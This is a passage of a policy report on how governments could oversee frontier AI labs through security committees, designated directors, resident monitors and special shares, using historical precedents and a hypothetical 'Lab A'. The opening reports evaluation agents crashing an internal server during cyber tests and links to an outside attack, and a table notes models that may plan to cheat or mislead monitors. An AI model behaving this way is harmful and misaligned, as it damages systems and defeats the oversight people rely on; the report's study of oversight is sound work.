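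The 2026 incident is less encouraging. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that it need not be stopped. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about any of this. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Christiano, who joined later, is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

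Government approval would fix some of these weaknesses. Members would find it safer to say no if the company could not easily dismiss them. Those with security clearances could read classified intelligence about attempts to steal the weights. The duty to report violations, which comes with approval, might matter more. Members of a FOCI committee must tell the government about violations they know of. Under a similar duty, a committee at OpenAI could have told officials about the June warning before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if employees had passed the warning to the committee.

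However, approval would not create more experts. OpenAI's committee gained a specialist in Christiano, but he is also a senior adviser at CAISI, where he now has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The government therefore lost his help with the tests it might want a committee to rely on. Approval would also let officials keep out qualified people they found inconvenient.

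### Lab A's decision

Suppose a new law gives Lab A a committee with three outside members approved by CAISI and two company officers. If the law simply copies the FOCI rules, the security officer confirms that only authorized staff can reach the weights and that the network map is up to date. The committee then has no reason to object, and the managers can start using the model that week. The safety team's disagreement never comes up because it doesn't involve secret information.

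Suppose the law also requires the committee's consent before Lab A uses any model much stronger than its latest release. The managers would have to submit the test results and the safety team's dissent. The outside members could block the plan by three votes to two, but they would more likely approve it with conditions. They might limit the number of copies running, forbid internet access, require someone to read the logs daily, and ask to see the results after 30 days. This would be an improvement, because people from outside the company would have a say before the model ran.

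The committee would still depend on managers for most of its information unless it had its own technical staff. It would also need to meet far more often than once a quarter, since a lab competing closely with others would press hard for an answer within days.

The hardest question would be what to do when tests are inconclusive. FOCI puts the burden of proof on the company, and a law could do the same to Lab A by forbidding internal use until the managers persuade the committee that the precautions are adequate. Without such a rule, three part-time members would have to justify an expensive delay because of a danger nobody could demonstrate, and they would probably let the model run. Lab A has no security clearance to lose, so the law would also need another penalty for managers who went ahead without asking, such as a large fine or a court order to shut the model down.

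## What could a government-designated director do?

A single director has broad rights to learn what a company is doing but very little power to change it. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where state law puts the board in charge of the business. Without needing to win a vote, each director gets the papers for board meetings, can question the managers who attend, and can inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job.

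Private investors use board seats for much the same reason. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms insist on seats to reduce the risk of backing a start-up. But the firms don't rely on a seat alone, because they usually also take preferred shares, which often carry vetoes over major decisions. The federal government has seldom appointed directors to private companies. James Brower of the law firm Morrison Foerster called its right to appoint directly to US Steel's board "extremely rare".

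### One vote in nine

Suppose Lab A's board has nine members and the government names one. Under Delaware's default rules, five directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. If everyone attends, a plan needs five votes, so the government's director changes the result only when the other eight split four to four.

If each of those eight voted independently and was equally likely to vote either way, they would split evenly in 70 of 256 possible combinations, or about 27% of the time. But boards usually back their managers. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of supporting a plan, the chance of an even split would fall to about 0.5%.

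A lone director can at least force the others to hold a meeting and discuss the plan, because a Delaware board can act without meeting only if every director consents. That might delay the plan by a few days.

If the company's charter or a federal law said that Lab A couldn't take certain steps without the designated director's consent, the director could block those steps even if the other eight directors voted for them. But he or she would still need four colleagues' votes to make the company do anything, such as double the security budget or shut down a model that is already running.

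A consent requirement also differs from a veto when the director does nothing, because the plan has to wait instead of going ahead. Managers in a hurry would therefore have to give a director whose consent they needed the information he or she wanted.

Even a board majority's legal power may not be enough to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that within five days Altman was back and all but one of the old directors had lost their seats. Employees might find it harder to drive out a government appointee, but they could still threaten to leave.

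### Whom does the director serve?

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own or anyone else's. These duties are the same however a director gets the seat, according to a summary of work by Charles Elson and Nichols Goossen in Young Conaway's *Government as Regulator and/or Shareholder* (2016). The Delaware Supreme Court similarly held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that people who serve on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary owe their full duty to each.

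This leaves directors plenty of room to be cautious. A director who votes against using Lab A's model because a disaster could destroy the company is serving the shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business judgement. Conflict arises when the reason comes from outside the company. For example, an official might tell the director to support a loss-making project for the Pentagon, or to delay a product until after an election. Obeying could breach the duty of loyalty, but a director who refused would not be representing the government.

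Labour unions have faced the same problem. The law firm Honigman describes a Michigan case in which the United Auto Workers invested in a broadcasting company and designated two directors. A plaintiff accused the directors of pursuing the union's political aims instead of profit. They won at trial on the facts, but they had little legal guidance about how far they could put the union's goals first.

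Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. This makes a vote to delay a dangerous model easier to defend than it would be at an ordinary corporation. But the directors must do the balancing themselves and can't substitute a government order for their own judgment.

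FOCI agreements are meant to remove the conflict by contract. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, found that they are written to override state-law duties, so that an outside director fulfils those duties by acting in a way "believed to be in the U.S. national interest". Verstein points out that, in theory, such a director would have to pursue a trivial gain in security even at outrageous expense to the company. It isn't clear that a contract can displace state law in this way, so a federal statute, such as the Sanders bill, would be safer.

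A statute should also deal with confidentiality. Directors normally have to keep board business private, so a designated director who reported concerns from a meeting to CAISI, as the role requires, might be breaching that duty.

### An approved director or an instructed one

The government could approve an independent director whom the company has found, as it does under FOCI, and then let that person use their own judgment. Or it could send a representative who votes as an agency directs.

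An instructed representative gives officials a predictable vote, but one vote in nine has little influence. Officials may also learn less, because the other directors have a reason to settle sensitive matters before the meeting. An independent director is more likely to keep colleagues' trust and has a much smaller conflict of loyalty, but may gradually adopt the managers' views.

The United States used an intermediate version during the Second World War, when an official called the Alien Property Custodian took over enemy-owned companies in the country and put directors on their boards. Verstein notes that these directors had the same duties as any other director but could consult the Custodian's office about policy.

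A director's expertise also matters. The government put Louis Johnson, a well-connected outsider, in charge of one of those companies, General Dyestuff, which sold German dyes. Johnson knew little about the business, and wrote that the board would have been lost without the knowledge of Ernest Halbach, who had run the company before the seizure. A director of a frontier lab who can't understand a safety evaluation would depend on the lab's managers in the same way.

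FOCI offers little evidence that a lone director would be effective, because it seldom relies on one. In the 2015 figures that Verstein obtained, government-approved members dominated the board at about 90% of nearly 400 companies. Their positions were also very secure, and a former senior official could not recall any outside director being removed in five years. Even with those advantages, Verstein judged the security results mixed. A single director at Lab A would be a much weaker version of this arrangement.

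### The Second Bank of the United States

The United States has put directors on private boards before. The most famous case was the Second Bank of the United States, which ended in a political fight. Congress chartered the bank in 1816, and it held the federal government's money. The government owned a fifth of the stock, and the president named five of the 25 directors with the Senate's consent.

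*Removal of Deposits*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the bank in July 1832 and then decided to withdraw the public's money. In 1833 he asked the government directors what was happening inside the bank, and they sent him reports in April and August.

The government directors had found that a committee chosen by the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, was making large loans without the full board. No government director had sat on that committee that year. The board had also let Biddle spend whatever he liked on publications defending the bank, some of which attacked federal officials, without accounting for each payment. Jackson credited the government directors with strenuous efforts to stop these practices from within, but they failed because the other directors outnumbered them four to one.

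The directors' reports mattered because someone outside the bank could act on them. Treasury Secretary Roger Taney cited them to justify moving the government's deposits to other banks, which he began doing on October 1, 1833. But he also said he would have moved the deposits anyway, because the bank's charter was about to expire.

The legal role of the government's five directors was in dispute from then on. Jackson called them public officers and sentinels, and pointed out that the government would keep its five seats even if it sold all its stock. In a February 1834 report by Jackson's opponent Daniel Webster, the Senate Committee on Finance answered that they had exactly the same powers and duties as the other twenty directors and were not agents of the government. The committee also saw nothing secret about the loans, which appeared in books that any director could read. It agreed that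 every director should tell both the government and the stockholders about a violation of the charter, but not that the government's directors had a special duty to watch everything else.

The Senate then punished the directors who had written the reports. It rejected one of them, Henry Gilpin, by 24 votes to 20 on February 27, according to Voteview's *23rd Congress > Senate > Vote 11*. Jackson renominated Gilpin and three others. The Senate refused all four, and Jackson declared that he would nominate nobody else, as The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that June.

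The bank's directors, however, accused the administration of abusing its power. They said that soon after Jackson's election they had received a hint to consult the new administration's political views, and that the attacks on the bank began when they refused, The Spectator reported in January 1834. The Senate later demanded any report in which a government director had told the executive about loans to George Poindexter, a senator who had become Jackson's enemy, according to Jackson's *Special Message* of January 1835. A director who can see everything can see information that is useful in a political fight, which at a frontier lab might include what a politician had asked a chatbot.

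### Union Pacific and Crédit Mobilier

Congress gave government directors a stronger role at the Union Pacific Railroad, which built the eastern part of the first transcontinental line with federal loans and land. An 1864 law provided for 15 directors elected by stockholders and five appointed by the president. At least one government director had to sit on every committee, which would have stopped Biddle from shutting them out. Government directors also had to visit the line and answer the interior secretary's questions, and they could not own stock in the railroad.

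The fraud happened anyway. Thomas Durant, a Union Pacific executive, set up a construction company called Crédit Mobilier so that he and other insiders could profit from building the railroad without bearing its risks, according to PBS's *The Crédit Mobilier Scandal*. The insiders were in effect on both sides of the contracts, so they could overcharge the railroad. Crédit Mobilier paid dividends of 805% in one year, according to American Heritage, which puts its total profit between $33 million and $50 million. A federal commission later estimated the insiders' cash profit from construction at $23.3 million, Trains magazine reports.

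The government directors sat on the railroad's board while this was happening. Anything they told the Interior Department did not stop the contracts, and the public learned the story from the *New York Sun* in 1872, three years after the line was completed. The House select committee's *Credit Mobilier Investigation* of February 1873 examined allegations that Congressman Oakes Ames had bribed colleagues with Crédit Mobilier stock.

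The House censured Ames and James Brooks, a New York congressman who was also a government director. Brooks had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The 1864 law barred government directors from owning stock in the railroad, but the profits went to Crédit Mobilier, the construction company. A similar rule for Lab A would need to cover stock in its suppliers, investors and rivals as well as in the lab itself.

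### Comsat and Fannie Mae

In 1962 Congress authorized the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build a commercial satellite network. Of its 15 directors, communications companies elected six, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. President Johnson's choices in 1964 included the head of the country's largest union federation and the chairman of General Motors, both of whom already had demanding jobs. Comsat had no scandal comparable to Crédit Mobilier, so we can learn little from its history about how such directors would act in a crisis.

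At Fannie Mae, which buys and guarantees home loans, shareholders elected 13 of the 18 directors and the US president appointed the other five. In 2004 its regulator reported serious accounting failures, and Fannie Mae eventually had to reduce its past earnings by $6.3 billion. The regulator concluded in 2006 that the board had failed to stay sufficiently informed or to act independently of the chief executive. The problems arose while presidential appointees sat on the board, but the regulator's examiners were the ones who exposed them.

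President Bush stopped filling the five presidentially appointed seats on Fannie Mae's board in 2004, and they were still empty when the government took control of the company in September 2008. We therefore can't blame presidential directors for failing to prevent the final collapse. But the seats may have done harm earlier by encouraging investors to believe that the government stood behind the company. A federal director at an AI lab could similarly lead people to believe that its models were safe.

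No government director in these four cases demonstrably stopped a serious abuse by voting against it. The sample is small, and a director who quietly talks a board out of a bad idea leaves little trace. Still, the one clear effect came at the Second Bank, where directors passed information to an official who already had the power to act.

### When a director becomes part of the government

Jackson's claim that these directors were public officers would have legal consequences today. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint principal federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. Under *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) and earlier Supreme Court decisions, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under federal law.

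A director with one ordinary vote probably doesn't hold federal office, because the power to vote on a company's business comes from corporate law. Brooks's career fits this reading, since he served in the House and on the railroad's board at the same time even though the Constitution forbids members of Congress to hold federal office.

If a federal statute required a director's consent before Lab A could use a model, however, that director would in effect be a regulator, deciding what a private company could do. Congress would be wise to treat the post as a federal office and have the president or the Commerce Secretary fill it. Letting the company choose a candidate for a CAISI official to approve, as in FOCI arrangements, would risk a lawsuit.

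Job security would also be harder to provide. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of protection against removal for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nominally private body that oversees auditors. An officer with a strong veto might therefore have less protection against removal by the president than a FOCI director has against removal by shareholders.

A separate question is whether a government presence on the board turns the lab itself into a "state actor". This matters because the First Amendment and most other constitutional rights bind the government and not private businesses. The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak had refused to display an artist's political billboard at Penn Station in New York, and argued that it was a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had created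 Amtrak by special law to pursue governmental goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its board. The president named six of the nine directors.

Lab A with one government director meets none of these conditions. In 1974 the Court treated Conrail, a freight railroad, as private even though the president could directly or indirectly appoint eight of its 15 directors, because that control was not permanent. An appeals court reached the same result in 1996 for Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's smaller rival, where the president appointed five of the 18 directors. Half of each board, as Sanders wants, would also be just short of a majority.

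A particular decision can still count as the government's own if officials coerced it. If an agency ordered its director to withhold consent, Lab A could challenge the refusal as government action even though the company remained private. The Takings Clause determines whether Lab A's owners could also demand compensation for the forced board seat.

### Lab A's boardroom

Lab A's managers have never needed a board vote to use a model in research, so they don't ask for one before using the new model. The designated director first learns about it from a quarterly paper, six weeks after the lab started using it. He asks for the test results and the safety team's objections and receives several hundred pages, but he has no staff to help him read them.

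The director persuades the chair to put the matter on the next agenda and argues for a pause, but the board votes eight to one to continue. If the law lets him report to CAISI, he can tell the government something it probably didn't know. The report might still have no effect unless officials have clear authority to stop internal use, which the SAFE AI Act draft may not give them.

Under a better law, the director could have been useful even if he lost every vote. The law would have let him see the plan before work started and given him some technical staff, both of which a security committee would also need. It would have given him a seat on every committee that dealt with the model and let CAISI act on his report.

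If the plan required the director's consent, he could stop it himself, at least until the managers had answered his questions. They might then call the work an evaluation, or divide it into pieces too small to need his approval, so the law would have to define internal use broadly. The managers might also appeal to the White House. If it wanted Lab A to move faster, it could tell an instructed director to agree, and Lab A could later cite the government's consent if something went wrong.

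## What would resident monitors see, and would they stay independent of the lab?

A designated director mostly learns what managers put in the board papers, but a resident monitor can read the records behind those papers, question the people who wrote them, and come back the next day. The United States has long had resident monitors in nuclear power plants and the largest banks. They have plenty of access, but regulators in both industries have struggled to keep them independent.

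### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The government began posting inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974 as a pilot, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 sped up the program, and by 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at every operating site. Each plant now has at least two.

Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require the plant's owner to give inspectors a rent-free office where no one can see or overhear them. Inspectors who have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

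The NRC explains that on an ordinary day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They also hear safety concerns from employees, and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. Their main role is to supply information. A resident who finds something serious tells the operators and NRC managers, and the agency decides whether to take enforcement action. It can fine the owner or shut the reactor.

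The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs few people for its resident inspection program. NRC's *Benchmarking* counted 119 residents at 57 locations, about 4% of the agency's staff. Reactor owners help pay for the agency through fees.

### Teams assigned to banks

Bank supervisors do more reading and less walking around. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams spent most of their time on figures that the banks sent them daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They also met executives and specialists, and might ask how someone had decided that a risk was acceptable. Supervisors generally start by checking whether a bank manages its risks properly, and examine the underlying data if they doubt the answers.

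Resident monitors have a good deal of discretion. They can choose what to investigate, and they can ask for a change informally before resorting to a formal order.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises the largest national banks, tends to station examiners in the banks' offices, while British regulators usually don't. One advocate of supervising AI labs concludes that dedicated attention matters more than being on site. A team that follows one company continuously learns its systems, habits and key people. It can do most of this remotely because most of a lab's work leaves a digital record, whereas nuclear inspectors need to see pipes and valves. The main exception would be tests that need direct access to model weights, which are safer to run inside the lab than on a copy held by the government.

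This is mostly convincing, but placing a monitor on site has one advantage over remote access, in that an employee with a worry can talk to the monitor in person without leaving a message on the company's systems.

### The case for supervising labs

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills argues for bringing this approach to frontier labs. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. His main reason is uncertainty, since detailed rules would soon be outdated and many of the worst risks are still speculative. He wants the government to learn first and impose constraints when it finds a reason to.

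Congress would prohibit some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also find out about capabilities that a lab had not announced and watch how it used its own models.

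The prohibition would give Lab A its only reason to accept supervision. But a threshold based on computing power could miss a lab that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

Wills accepts that giving supervisors discretion has drawbacks. They might act arbitrarily, block useful products or leave companies unsure how to comply, and hackers might target them for the secrets they hold. He thinks careful design can manage these problems. A lab might still reasonably prefer a strict written rule to a lenient supervisor who may change their mind.

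### What a monitor would need to read

A monitor should be able to see whatever the lab's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. The table lists the main items.

| Material | What it could show | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces (the working that models write out before answering) | Whether a model planned to cheat on a task or mislead its users | A model may not write down everything that led to its answer |
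| Logs of internal use | Which research jobs use a new model, and which systems it has reached | People can't read it all, so monitors need software to search it |
| Versions of a model that do not refuse requests | What the model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards | These versions are dangerous to copy or move |
| Safeguard tests | How easily testers got past the filters | The lab picks the attacks unless monitors can add their own |
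| Risk assessments and staff messages | Where safety staff disagreed, and who overruled them | Managers can settle things in person |
| Model weights and training data | Signs of tampering or hidden behaviour | The tools for reading them are immature, and access creates a security risk |

Monitors would have less need to see the lab's training algorithms, which are among its most valuable commercial secrets, so a law could deny them access to the algorithms except in special cases.

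This material would be harder to interpret than a reactor's logbook. Nuclear engineers have an accepted measure of risk, the estimated frequency of core damage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks in AI, and that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. A monitor could read everything in the table and still not know whether Lab A's model was safe, but could more reliably establish whether the managers had tested it honestly and followed their own rules.

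### Evidence that supervision changes conduct

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies savings and loan associations, which were mainly mortgage lenders. An office move in 1983 provided unusually good evidence of how supervision affected their risk taking. The regional body that supervised them in five states, including Texas and Arkansas, moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders.

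The move had nothing to do with the lenders' finances and didn't change the rules they had to follow, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered lenders in those states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move. By the end of 1985, the share of assets in risky property investments had risen over 7 percentage points more at the lenders that had lost their supervisors. These lenders also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look stronger. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30% and led to about 24 more failures, costing the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

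Oil prices do not seem to explain the pattern. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, but lenders in Arkansas, which produced little, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change.

The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts sent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections. These visitors knew almost nothing about the individual lenders, which is some evidence against the view that supervision needs long familiarity to work. Kandrac and Schlusche think the effect might have been larger if the visitors had known more.

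The experiment does not show that watching alone is enough. The lenders had lost supervisors who could press their boards for corrections. A separate group of examiners, who gathered facts but could not ask for changes, had much smaller staff losses. But the number of examinations fell by 28%, and most became visits of less than a day, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer and shorter examinations. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), attributes the result to the loss of both supervision and examination.

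Bank supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank may get more scrutiny than a similar bank in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, reports that the closely watched banks held safer loans and had steadier results, without lower growth or profits. This is encouraging for people who worry that monitors would slow American labs down, although a few weeks' delay probably matters less to a bank than to a lab racing its rivals.

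Nuclear power offers no comparable experiment, because every operating plant has had resident inspectors since 1981, and individual cases are harder to interpret. In 2020, a backup cooling system at the Diablo Canyon plant in California leaked about two months after an inspection. The NRC's inspector general looked into allegations that the inspection had been inadequate, and NRC staff replied that the inspectors had followed the proper procedures. Even if they did, that is not very reassuring, because the leak still appeared soon after the inspection.

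### How monitors come to side with the company

Industry capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it oversees, can happen without bribery. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) describes how regulators come to share an industry's outlook through common education or experience. It also notes that banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and can sometimes switch to another regulator, which gives the OCC a reason to keep them happy. The prospect of a well-paid job at a bank also influences regulators.

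AI monitors would face all of this. Many would come from the labs or have friends there, and Wills warns that capture is especially likely when companies can pay much more than the government. If labs could choose among private verification organizations, those organizations would compete for their business, much as the OCC competes for banks. A single federal supervisor wouldn't face that competition, because labs couldn't switch to another.

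Regulators usually rotate inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the sites they oversee. The OCC moves the lead examiners of large banks every five years. The NRC limited residents to seven years at a plant until September 2025, when it raised the limit to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because the old limit forced inspectors to move repeatedly. The NRC has been weighing residents' objectivity against their experience since at least 1997, when more of them were leaving each year (NRC (1997)).

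The Department of Energy doesn't limit how long its site representatives can stay at one facility, and most stay for their whole career. The Department of Agriculture has no limit for its food inspectors either.

The NRC also has milder protections. Under NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and ask whether the inspector checks the company's information independently. Residents must spend a week a year inspecting another site. In 2025, the NRC gave itself its worst rating on its measure of this wider experience. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, blamed the government shutdown.

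Rotation would have an extra drawback at frontier labs. Only a few American companies train the most capable models, so a monitor who left one would probably move to a direct rival, knowing the first company's secrets. Five years is also a very long time in AI. A government might do better to keep monitors for two or three years and have a second team, based elsewhere, review their conclusions.

Waiting periods and higher pay can make a lab's job offers less tempting to monitors. Federal law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave their agency. Waiting periods can also discourage good people from becoming monitors, so they work best alongside higher pay. But legal permission to pay more is not enough. Congress gave the NRC new powers over hiring and pay in 2024. In the next two years it used them only to give 18 people bonuses totalling $335,000,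 according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, while losing about 500 more staff than it hired.

The record on enforcing such protections is poor. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC had no policy of checking its data for conflicts of interest when choosing examination teams. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that the OCC looked only at examiner rotation and the tone of its press coverage when it assessed its own risk of capture, and that it largely disagreed with GAO's criticisms. An earlier review commissioned by the OCC urged it to move resident examiners out of the largest banks and into shared offices, according to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*. The reviewers feared that residents would grow too close to managers and miss problems that affected several banks.

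Weak protections do not prove that any supervisor was captured. But GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019) recounts that before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, supervisors found underlying risks at big banks that later failed, but did not always act on them.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows that capture can also occur among the monitors' superiors, where rotating the monitors would not prevent it. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, and that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem.

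Politics can weaken supervision too. In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, with other recent cuts, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It kept two resident inspectors at each plant and justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved record. In April, it agreed to let plant operators lead security drills instead of the NRC after a transition ending by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In a September letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators questioned whether the agency had considered the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

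### The evaluators already inside

Two labs have given outsiders inside access without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

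OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Working in both companies should help METR notice when one lab takes a precaution that the other has skipped.

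These arrangements give METR much of the access that an NRC resident inspector has. Their main weakness is that they depend on the companies' continued consent. A lab that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to renew the agreement, whereas a reactor owner can't remove its NRC inspectors. An agreed scope also lets the company influence which questions an assessor asks. Even a short publication delay could matter if the report concerned a model already in use.

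A government monitor would have other advantages. Lying to a federal official about a matter within the official's authority is a crime, while misleading METR may be only a breach of contract. The monitor could also report to an agency able to stop the work. But evaluators who publish can tell the public things that government supervisors might keep to themselves. Bank supervisors promise confidentiality to encourage banks to be open, and that confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to notice if the supervisors have become too lenient. A law could combine the two models by requiring monitors to publish a summary of each serious finding and letting the agency, not the lab, decide what to redact.

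### When a monitor needs a warrant

A federal monitor might raise a Fourth Amendment problem that a private evaluator who enters by invitation does not, because the amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical business whose owner had turned them away. Such a warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because the agency doesn't need evidence of a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

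The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners can't expect much privacy. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car junkyard, set three conditions for these inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, inspecting without a warrant must be necessary for surprise or speed, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

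In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (alcohol, guns, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. One reason was that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Running a frontier lab arguably does, which helps the government's case, but labs have a much shorter history of regulation than mines or gun dealers. The Court also held that hotel owners must have a chance for neutral review of a demand for records before the city punishes them for refusing it.

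*Burger* is a problem for Wills's model, which depends on the discretion that the Court wants laws to limit. Congress could reduce the legal risk by making access a condition of a licence, as it is for nuclear plants, and by listing the records and systems that monitors may inspect. Monitors could get a warrant or a quick ruling from a judge to inspect anything else. A court might still ask whether Lab A had a real choice about accepting the licence, and the monitors' permanent physical presence could lead to a separate claim for compensation under the Takings Clause.

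### Lab A's monitor

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law like the one Wills proposes, and CAISI has assigned four monitors to Lab A. On Monday the managers circulate a plan to use the new model in research. One monitor reads it that afternoon, along with messages from two safety team members who object. She asks the managers how they became comfortable with the plan and learns that an important test used an earlier version of the model. She also sees in the logs that a small trial has already begun.

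By Thursday she has sent CAISI a memo, six weeks before the designated director would have heard of the plan. CAISI could then suspend the trial under the licensing law until Lab A repeated the test, but under the SAFE AI Act draft it might have the same information and be able to stop only a release.

The memo might also understate what the evidence shows. The monitor has worked beside these managers for two years, respects them, and knows that Lab A would pay her several times her current salary. She could describe the outdated test as a minor gap, and nobody at CAISI would know enough to disagree. A colleague who had never met the managers could catch this by reading the same records, if CAISI had enough staff to spare one. CAISI's leaders could also suppress a blunt memo, particularly if the White House wanted Lab A to move faster.

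If the managers had kept the plan off the company's systems, the monitor would probably have heard about it only from someone on the safety team. So the law would have to protect employees who talk to monitors from being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

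## What would a special share let the government stop?

The holder of a special share can block certain decisions listed in the company's charter, but may know little about its day-to-day activities. A resident monitor has roughly the opposite strengths.

### How a company creates one

A company's charter sets out its classes of shares and the rights of each. A Delaware company can add a special share in two ways. Its board and stockholders can vote to amend the charter, as U.S. Steel's did to make a different change in its *Certificate of Amendment*. If the charter already lets the board create new series of preferred stock, the board can act alone, as U.S. Steel's board did in its *Certificate of Designations of Series A Junior Preferred Stock*.

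Investors usually buy preferred stock for its prior claim on dividends, but a company can issue preferred stock that gives its holder control rights and no dividends. BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) provide for one special share of £1, which carries no vote and no right to profits. If BAE closed down, the government would get its £1 back before other shareholders were paid, but would get nothing more. Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026) listed one such share and about 8.4 billion ordinary ones. When a member of parliament asked what all the British special shares were worth, a minister replied that their value was impossible to estimate because nobody can trade them (Hansard (2003), the record of parliamentary debates).

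The share's power comes from a rule in the charter that bars the company from doing certain things without the holder's written consent. Changing the rule is normally one of those things, so even the owners of every ordinary share couldn't vote it away. In US Steel's charter, anything the company does without the required consent is "null and void ab initio", according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, which means it never had any legal effect. That is stronger than an ordinary contract, where the usual remedy for a breach is money.

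### The share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel announced its plan to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, but President Trump reopened the review and approved the purchase that June. As a condition of approval, US Steel issued the government a single "Class G" preferred share.

US Steel now needs government consent to change its name, move its headquarters or reduce the roughly $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028, according to S&P Global (2025). It can't close, idle or sell its Granite City works in Illinois before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, though it may idle them temporarily. Spotlight PA (2025) lists further vetoes over moving production or jobs abroad, buying competing American businesses, and certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official,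 told S&P Global that much of this resembled what CFIUS often does, but he knew of no earlier case of a company issuing stock to the government.

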